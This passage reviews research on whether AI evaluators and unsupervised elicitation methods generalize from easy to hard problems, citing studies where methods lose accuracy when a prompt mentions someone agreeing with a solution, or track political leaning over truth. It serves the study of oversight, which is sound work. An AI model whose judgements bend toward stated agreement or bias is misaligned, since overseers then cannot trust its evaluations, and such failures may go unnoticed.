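Later tests are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of models to rate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. They estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question, such that the model's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). They then split each dataset into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training improved results mainly at nearby levels and sometimes made them worse at distant ones.

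Human ratings of difficulty also corresponded poorly to how hard the problems were for the models. Problems that people call easy may therefore include some that are hard for a model, which could make a method appear to generalize further than it does. But Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to evaluate answers, so their results don't directly contradict Sun's claim that evaluators generalize better.

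Evaluators can weaken on hard problems too. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model was trained on mathematics with rewards from a judge model that never saw the answers. On the full training set, the judge's rewards worked as well as rewards based on the answer key. On 1,758 problems that the trained model had mostly failed, the judge's rewards still raised its score on a standard test by 1.9 points, but they were less effective than the answer key.

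Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which two kinds of method fail. The first trains simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, and applies them to harder tasks. The second uses no labels. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions. When the task was to decide whether political statements were true, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

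The easy-to-hard method did better at detecting malicious computer commands. It rated a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Chance would be 50%. Comparing numbers differs from these tasks much more than level 3 mathematics differs from level 4, so this is a harder test than Sun's.

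The researchers could see all these failures only because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that without those answers, a method could fail unnoticed until it does serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues say that a lab needs better ways to evaluate the true task before it can validate an easier substitute. A lab can at least measure how quickly its evaluator gets worse by training it on levels 1 and 2 and testing it separately on levels 3, 4 and 5. Beyond the last level with known answers, the lab has to assume that the trend continues. Consistency tests may catch an evaluator that contradicts itself there, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.
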